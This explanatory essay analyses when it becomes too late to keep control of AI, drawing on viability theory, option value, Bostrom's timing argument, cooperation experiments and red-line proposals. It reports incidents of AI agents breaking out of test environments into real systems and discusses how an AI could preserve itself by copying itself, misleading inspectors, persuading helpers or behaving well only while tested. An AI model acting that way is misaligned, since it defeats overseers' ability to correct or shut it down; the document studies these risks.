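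Ord's other example, an asteroid, is more useful here because it involves two kinds of action with separate deadlines. People could launch a mission to deflect the asteroid or start storing food. Ord learned that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten human extinction. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of a 1-kilometre one. With today's methods it is always too late to deflect the larger one, but it may not be too late to store food.

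### A falling ball and a net

Kokotajlo also published the Center on Long-Term Risk post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. A reader there agreed that people have to act before a disaster happens, but objected that the post treated the point of no return as a fact about the world. The reader argued that it exists only relative to a class of interventions, and gave the example of a falling 1-kilogram ball. The moment when it becomes impossible to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what people would use to stop it.

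Suppose they have a net that can stop anything with a momentum of up to 20 kg·m/s. Ignoring air resistance, the ball's momentum after t seconds is:

momentum = mass × gravity × time = 1 × 9.8 × t

The ball's speed reaches 20 metres per second after 20 ÷ 9.8, or about 2 seconds. A net twice as strong would still work after about 4 seconds, although the ball falls in the same way. The reader pointed out that it would therefore be odd to work out the point of no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

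People can change more than the strength of the net. Suppose the ball falls past a building 100 metres high, so that it hits the ground after about 4.5 seconds. A crew can push the net out of any window, but needs some time to get it ready:

| Strongest impact the net can take (kg·m/s) | Time the crew needs | Latest moment to start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 second | 1.0 seconds after the drop |
| 20 | Half a second | 1.5 seconds |
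| 40 | 1 second | 3.1 seconds |
| 45 | 1 second | 3.5 seconds |

The strongest net could catch the ball at any point in its fall, so the crew only needs to have it in place before the ball lands. With the weakest net, practice gives the slow crew an extra half-second. A forecast could also help. If the slow crew has the weakest net and learns which side of the building the ball will pass only after 1.5 seconds, it is too late to catch it. If someone told them in advance, the same crew would catch the ball with the same net.

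The claim that it is too late to keep control of AI is incomplete until someone specifies the safety methods and the institutions that have to agree on using them. Similarly, committed warming can't be calculated until someone specifies what stops.

### Does influence end on a particular day?

Kokotajlo agreed with the reader's point about interventions and said the post had allowed for it by defining the point of no return relative to a "we" with some influence over the future. That reply is fair, because the post's first sentences are about what people are able to do rather than a property of AI.

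The reader's deeper objection was that influence over something as complicated as AI probably doesn't end at an identifiable moment. By this reasoning, a pessimist should think that most of it has already been lost, some when OpenAI launched and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside all his other work to focus on alignment. Kokotajlo does say in the post that control might be lost over several years, and that this might already have begun. But the reader thought he had treated gradual loss as an afterthought, when any single date could only approximate it.

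Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from the influence people have now, so earlier losses don't count. That makes sense for someone choosing a career today, who can't act in 1960. But it also means the date moves whenever the loss is measured from a new starting point. Suppose a group's influence shrinks by 20% a year. Half of it will be gone in about three years and 90% in about ten, so the date depends on how large a loss counts as losing "most" of it. If the group asks again each year, starting from the influence it has left, the 90% mark will always be about ten years away, even when its influence is close to zero.

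A fixed standard would solve this. The group could define "too late" as the point when its best plan would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. If its best plan today would lower the chance by ten points, and that figure shrinks by 20% a year, the date is again about ten years away, but next year it will be about nine years away.

Another reader defended the post's practical point that people will lose much of their influence well before an AI does anything dramatic, so plans that ignore this make no sense. This is true whether the loss is sudden or gradual, but the two cases call for different timing. If influence holds steady until a sudden end, people can spend a few years learning first, provided they finish in time. If it shrinks by a fifth each year, each year of preparation has to make them at least 25% more effective to offset the loss.

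### The edge of the safe region

Mathematicians have a way to make the idea exact. Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book, studies when people can keep a changing system within acceptable limits. Let x be the state of the system and U the set of policies available to some group. Then define:

W(U) = all states x from which at least one policy in U leads to a safe outcome

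If a safe outcome means staying within the limits forever, mathematicians call W(U) the viability kernel. The point of no return is the moment when the system leaves W(U). For the ball and the weaker net, W(U) contains every state in which the ball is still in the air and moving at no more than 20 metres a second. Three seconds after the drop, the ball has left W(U), although it is still 56 metres up and has damaged nothing.

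Nobody can steer the system back into W(U) using the policies in U, because any state from which that was possible would already belong to W(U). People can recover only through luck or a new policy. For a single group making its own decisions, a new policy can only enlarge W(U) or leave it unchanged, because all the old policies remain available. But new options for a rival can easily make things worse.

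In 2016 Jobst Heitzig and colleagues used similar mathematics to classify the states of an environment that people are trying to manage. They used the term "shelters" for states in which conditions stay acceptable even if people stop managing, and distinguished these from states that stay acceptable only while management continues. Sometimes people can reach a shelter only by going through a bad period, and they then have to choose between lasting safety and avoiding the bad period.

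The ozone layer is heading towards a shelter, because once emissions have ended, chemistry and sunlight will restore it without further human action. But if people can control AI only by watching it constantly, they could stay in control for decades and then lose it because of a war or a budget cut. They would reach a shelter only if developers learned to build AI that stayed safe when nobody was watching it.

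Nobody can calculate W(U) for AI, since there are no reliable equations for how AI and governments will change. But the definition shows that anyone who says "too late" has to specify the outcome, the group, its options and how long each option takes. Suppose the rival in Kokotajlo's example, who is about to catch up, will finish in a year. If governments need two years to negotiate a treaty, a treaty is too late. If they had already ratified something like the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows 120 days to move large clusters of chips into monitored sites, they might still have time. The AI is equally advanced in both cases, but governments are better prepared in the second.

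Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe has the same structure. In the podcast interview *The Precipice* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), he described humanity's potential as the value of the best future people could realistically reach. A catastrophe destroys that potential by leaving only poor futures within reach. Deciding what is realistic requires a judgement about which policies are available. Ord thought slowing technological progress would be extremely difficult for humanity, because other countries would move ahead of any country that held back. He advised against trying and recommended improving institutions instead.

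That judgement may have been right in 2020, but the politics have changed. In September 2026 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the largest AI laboratories to discuss how to support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). Talks fall far short of a slowdown, but a policy that Ord had advised against even attempting was on the agenda six years later, so people's options can grow as well as shrink.

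### What the warnings of 2026 assume

Several experts in the field gave public warnings that autumn. They differ on what people could lose and which remedies would fail.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he left because he believes AI development is speeding up and is "not under control". He fears that the companies are gambling with people's lives. Coxon expects voluntary restraint by each company to fail because, as Fortune (2026) reports, he believes that OpenAI and Anthropic both care more about beating their competitors than about safety. He does not seem to think it is too late for joint action. According to Open's *'AI could kill us all'*, he described one incident as a "warning shot" and argued that such incidents could make agreements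 between the leading American laboratories more realistic. He also suggested that a temporary halt might be necessary in extreme circumstances.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). In the ball example, this means the net doesn't exist yet. It could still arrive in time, but it isn't an option now.

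The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, is worried about AI agents that act on their own. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, calls the year's cybersecurity incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. This implies that control has not yet been lost, a weaker claim than the headline a week later about "losing control" might suggest. RTL Today reports that Bengio's examples of what people could lose range from a working banking system to, at the extreme, humanity itself. He thinks current security measures are inadequate, but he still expects treaties, institutions and democratic safeguards to work if society has time to build them. He is also pursuing a technical remedy through LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI, which has just received US$216 million from Canada and Germany.

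In one part of his warning, Bengio describes a future where agents can get through the security of "any company". Researchers can measure how close agents are to that by testing them against well-defended networks, and then compare the trend with the time a treaty would take. If agents would get there in two years and the treaty would take five, Bengio's preferred remedy would be too late for that danger, though not necessarily for others.

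Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), a magazine article about the industry's growing alarm, uses the climate term in its title. It opens with the question of whether companies and governments can agree to act, so the loss at stake is their chance to reach an agreement. "Tipping point" may describe the alarm better than the technology. If each resignation made the next one easier, concern could spread by itself, much as Grodzins thought neighbourhoods tipped. Evidence for this would have to show that researchers resigned because others had, and not because they had all seen the same incidents.

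Geoffrey Irving has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. According to the essay's title, the answers will come only when it is too late, so he expects waiting for evidence to fail.

Whether it is too late depends on how much people can still change the probability of disaster, not on how high it is. Irving's 50% could be an average of 10% if people act well and 90% if they don't, in which case their choices matter enormously. It could also be 50% whatever anyone does, in which case it would already be too late in Kokotajlo's sense, even though humanity had an even chance of surviving. Ord's figures are more informative because they include the effect of people's choices. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk for this century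 would be about one in three if people mostly went on ignoring it, and that they could remove nearly all of it if they made a serious effort. His estimate of one in six reflects a guess that they will do about half of what they could. Anyone who publishes a single probability could make it much more useful by also estimating how far the best available policy would lower it.

### Control or a near miss?

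In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack ended without a lasting loss of control. Optimists could see this as evidence that people can stop misbehaving AI agents, and pessimists as a lucky escape.

The better reading depends on how the attack came to an end. Ord describes a much more dangerous case from 1962 in the Future of Life Institute interview. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear weapon. The captain ordered the crew to fire it, and the political officer agreed. On any other submarine in the group, that would have been enough. But the group's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board, and he talked the captain out of it. Nobody died, but this was hardly evidence that the safeguards worked.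 (Ord adds that a lot about the episode is unknown, and that the captain might have backed down anyway.)

An incident shows control, rather than a near miss, if the outcome would have been the same without anything accidental. OpenAI would have had control, at least over agents of that ability, if its monitoring caught them because engineers had designed it to catch such behaviour, and staff could then shut them down. It would have been a near miss if an employee happened to look at the right log, or if the agents stopped because they had already reached their goal.

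Fortune reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. The pause shows that the companies could still stop this activity when they chose to, though the added safeguards suggest that they no longer trusted the existing ones.

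Two good outcomes are also very little evidence that future incidents will end well. If half of all such incidents led to lasting harm, two in a row would still end well a quarter of the time. Later agents will be more capable, so even a long run of good outcomes would not guarantee another.

A near miss can leave people safer if they respond to it. Ord predicted in 2020 that near misses would probably alert people to the danger of AI. By mid-September 2026 he was partly right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had started work on a shared standards body, but Donald Trump had just dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", RTL Today reports.

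### A ball that could dodge the net

Unlike the ball in the example, an AI might react to attempts to stop it. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports Bengio's concern that AI systems could develop "preservation goals" of their own, which would in effect make them humanity's competitors.

Removing carbon dioxide is slow and expensive, but the gas doesn't damage the machines that remove it. An AI system that acted to keep itself running, by contrast, might copy itself to other computers, mislead the people inspecting it or persuade some of them to help. Each success would take away one of the policies in U and give the system more time to prepare for the next attempt, so the loss of control could sustain itself, much as change does past a climate tipping point.

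If the AI responds to what people do, the problem becomes mathematically a game. A state is in the safe region only if people have a strategy that works whatever the AI does in response. This region is usually smaller, and never larger, than it would be if the AI did not respond to people.

This possibility is the best reply to the LessWrong reader. A point of no return would still be relative to a class of interventions, but that would hardly matter if an AI could defeat every intervention that any group had. Governments, companies and researchers would all pass their points of no return together, so the date would no longer depend much on whose interventions were considered. It would be a real threshold, even if nobody could predict when it would come.

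An AI could also escape human control in stages. A system might evade an employee's command to stop but still depend on a data centre whose owner could cut the power. It would need working copies elsewhere to survive the power cut, and far more than that to survive a joint effort by several governments. Researchers can test the early stages on an isolated network by checking whether a model notices a planned shutdown, whether it tries to prevent it, and whether the attempt works against people who are expecting one.

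Failing a test would be strong evidence that a model is dangerous. Passing would be weaker evidence of safety, because a model that recognised the test might behave well until it was over. The warning signs in a climate system, by contrast, don't depend on whether anyone is measuring them.

People might also be able to switch off an AI but refuse to because they had come to depend on it. They could still change their minds, as long as the means of shutdown still worked. The owners of large data centres could occasionally rehearse a full shutdown and record how long it takes, to learn how much warning they would need.

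## Does a risk of irreversible harm justify acting before the evidence is in?

By the time anyone can prove that a technology is dangerous, the harm may already be permanent. But a government that restricts everything that might be dangerous gives up the benefits of whatever turns out to be safe. Economists first worked out how to weigh these two mistakes in decisions about land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered when to develop a wild area that nobody could later restore. They found that a planner who expects to learn more about the area's value should be slower to develop it than one who ignores that prospect, even if neither minds taking risks. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

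### What waiting is worth

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which nobody can withdraw afterwards. A safe model brings society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.1, the model is harmful, in which case it still brings a benefit of 10 in the first period but causes harm of 150 in the second.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
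| Publish now | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 4 |
| Wait, find out whether the model is safe, and publish only if it is | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Release now in a form that the developer can withdraw before any harm | 10 + 0.9 × 10 | 19 |
| Wait but learn nothing | Publishing later would be worth 9 − 15 = −6, so never publish | 0 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Waiting is still better because the developer can use what it learns. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here the quasi-option value is 9, the difference in value between waiting with learning and waiting without it.

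Delay is justified only if releasing the model is irreversible and the developer would learn something by waiting. If the developer can withdraw the model in time, releasing now is worth 19 and waiting is worth 9. If the developer would learn nothing by waiting, releasing now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 0.

Real cases fall between these extremes. If tests during the wait would catch only some harmful models but never raise a false alarm, waiting is better than releasing now only if the tests catch more than two-thirds of the harmful ones. If the tests are perfect but the developer has more than a one in three chance of withdrawing a harmful model in time, releasing now is better. The odds of harm matter too. With perfect tests and no possibility of withdrawal, waiting is better only if the model has more than a 1 in 15 chance of being harmful.

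Someone who wants a delay should therefore say what people will learn during it, and by when. "Irreversible" answers only half of the question.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, suggests that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In the example, the ability to withdraw the model raises the value of the best choice from 9 to 19, so it is worth giving up as much as 10 to have it. A developer can keep this option by running the model on its own servers and selling access. Doing so gives up some benefits, including the research and competition that open weights would have made possible. If those benefits are worth less than 10, selling access is better than either publishing the weights or waiting.

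### Waiting can also do permanent harm

Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. The developer who waits never gets back the first period's benefit of 10. The calculation already counts that loss, but people who argue for precaution often leave it out.

Spending on prevention can also be irrecoverable. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, which owners can't easily convert to another use. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide is also hard to convert. If climate change turned out to be milder than expected, investors would not get their money back, so they have a reason to wait for better evidence before building it.

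In 1996 the economist Charles Kolstad analysed the two irreversibilities together. In his model, the prospect of learning justifies extra emission cuts now only if people might later want emissions below zero. Otherwise they could correct an early mistake by cutting harder later. That condition may have seemed remote in 1996, but scientists now recommend removing carbon dioxide to bring temperatures back down. Kolstad's general point still holds, though. When both action and inaction are hard to undo, irreversibility alone doesn't show which to choose.

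For AI, the gravest permanent loss from waiting would be the deaths of people whom a more advanced technology might have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument about superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when:

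(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Safety research could lower the risk from superintelligence before it is built, so the practical choice is when to build it. With 40 years left on average, a person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. If the risk from superintelligence is 20%, waiting another year therefore improves the average person's chances only if it lowers that risk by more than about two percentage points. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best delay is less than ten years. It is short when safety research goes very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when it goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

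Bostrom would often place the pause late, when developers have a system capable enough to deploy but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers could then test the real system and launch it sooner if it kept passing or later if it kept failing. This is another example of the option value of waiting, which is greatest when people can learn fastest. The argument assumes that developers can safely contain the system while they study it.

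Bostrom states that his calculation counts only people alive today. In a 2003 paper, he showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a year's delay would lose about a millionth of that future, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify it. Most of the disagreement about timing comes from whether to count future generations.

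In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. His reading is partly fair, because in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan speeds up development. But the plan usually includes a pause at the end, and Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

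Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to secret military programmes, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban. He gives no probabilities for these political predictions, but each outcome would be difficult to reverse.

### Learning by waiting or learning by using

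Governments also have to decide how quickly to let AI spread through the economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some of the industries that adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

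An industry should switch when the yearly gain exceeds:

chance of a disaster that year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss from being stuck

In their main example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the industries using the new technology would be stuck with it, so the first two terms multiply to about 0.5% a year at the start. The chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40.

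In the model, the best plan is to start with the industries where misuse would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage from misuse grows with its abilities. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the output, a better technology should spread faster.

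In this model, private companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative. The 20% is double a survey's estimate of existential risk, and damages are assumed to be one to five times an industry's output. The model's more important assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology.

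Gans (2024) changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. He compares this with "lab learning", where researchers can discover the harm before anyone adopts AI. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes what a government should do in the first period. An optimistic government is one that would adopt AI based on what it already knows, and a pessimistic one would not.

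| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt more | Adopt less if optimistic; perhaps adopt some if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Adopt less if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

If a harm can be discovered only through use, a long delay mostly postpones the discovery. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans argues for small experiments while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn something from early use, but leave such experiments to future work.

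The earlier example shows when a small experiment is worth running. Suppose the developer offers the model to a tenth of its users in the first period, the trial reveals for certain whether the model is harmful, and any harm is proportional to the number of users. Even if those users can never give the model up, the trial is worth 1 + 9 − 1.5, or 8.5, almost as much as waiting for a perfect laboratory test. If the developer can withdraw the model from them, the trial is worth 10, slightly more than waiting. But if a trial on a tenth of users has only a one in ten chance of revealing the harm, as Gans assumes, finding no harm would be too weak a result to justify expanding the release.

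The right way to gather evidence depends on the harm. Researchers can measure a model's hacking ability on an isolated network before its release, but nobody could have learned in a laboratory whether doctors lose skill after months of relying on AI. A trial also requires control over who takes part, so it won't work for published model weights, which any early user could copy to everyone else.

### Do people cooperate to avoid a threshold they can't locate?

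Option value is a guide for a single decision-maker, but AI has many, and each might prefer the others to hold back. Warnings about points of no return are partly attempts to persuade them all to act, and economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether a threshold persuades people to do so.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Germany play a game for real money in groups of ten. Each player could contribute to a common pool up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each group member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost €15. Before contributing, players could propose a target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

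| What the players knew | Average chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss anywhere from €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold anywhere from 100 to 200, loss of €15 | 77 | None |
| Both uncertain | 80 | None |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold's location made it collapse. The players still talked as if they meant to succeed. In the third version, they proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged about 158 in total, but contributed less than half of what they had pledged.

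Their behaviour made financial sense for each of them. When the threshold is known and the others have contributed 135 chips, the last player can save €15 by spending €6 on the remaining 15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, another €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The buyer also gets €0.05 back from the pool, so the chip is worth at most €0.20 to the buyer, although it is worth up to €2 to the group.

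If the possible thresholds cover a range of R chips, buying that extra chip pays only when:

15 ÷ R + 0.05 > 1

R therefore has to be below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction on 500 students, using five ranges centred on 150 chips. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups out of ten made certain of avoiding the loss, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed, so narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20, a large scientific improvement, did not help any group avoid the loss.

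A newer experiment gave a less bleak result. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people at an Australian university played in groups of six over ten rounds, so they could see whether others kept their promises. Nine groups out of ten reached a known threshold of $120. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, three groups out of ten contributed $120, but average contributions fell only from $119 to $101.

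Halfway through, some groups also received a warning that narrowed the range. A warning of $84 to $156 barely helped. After a warning of $108 to $132, seven of ten groups reached $120, up from three, though with so few groups the difference could be chance. Only two of the ten contributed the $132 needed to guarantee their safety, which was just $22 a player.

These results are discouraging for AI. The players knew that a threshold existed, what units it was measured in and what range it lay in, whereas nobody knows any of these things about the point at which people would lose control of AI. A warning that this point is "close" gives each developer little reason to stop while the others continue, and research that narrows the uncertainty may not change what developers do until the estimates are very precise.

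A much larger loss could change that. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the range of possible thresholds that players can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. If each player stood to lose €150, cooperation could be worthwhile even if the threshold might lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Developers who believed that crossing the threshold would kill them might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty about where it lies. But they disagree about whether crossing it would kill them, and holding back could cost them far more than a few euros. The experiments did not test losses that large, and students playing for small sums are an imperfect guide to how governments would behave.

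Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should rely less on fear of the threshold and more on penalties they control. The ozone treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so a country was better off joining as long as enough others did. Members of an AI treaty, too, could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that didn't sign.

### Drawing a line by agreement

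People can choose a line well short of a threshold even when nobody can find the threshold itself. In 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026.

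Defenders of red lines argue that governments can agree on what they would never accept without settling when, or whether, AI will become uncontrollable. A red line also gives everyone the same place to stop, which the players with an uncertain threshold lacked. It is easiest to agree on early, while no developer is close enough to the line to lose much by accepting it. And because the line refers to something people can observe, the complaint by Kopp and colleagues that uncertain climate thresholds make poor targets only partly applies to it.

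Critics doubt that the lines can be precise enough to enforce. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves to run as separate programs, and announced that AI had crossed the self-replication line. But the researchers had told the models to do it and given them the software they needed. Depending on how one reads the rule, that may count as human approval and assistance. A line defined by computing power would be easier to measure but would soon go out of date, because training keeps getting cheaper. Some governments also object to the approach itself. Days after the Global Call, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

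A more basic difficulty is that crossing an agreed line brings no automatic penalty. A group that fell one chip short of 150 always lost its money, but a company that trains a model slightly past a red line may suffer no harm and gain a lead over its rivals. Others may then conclude that the line was arbitrary, and in one sense they would be right, since it is deliberately set short of the real danger. The line settles where to stop, but governments still have to set a penalty that outweighs the advantage of crossing it. They would need to agree in advance which test counts, who runs it and what happens to a developer whose model fails.
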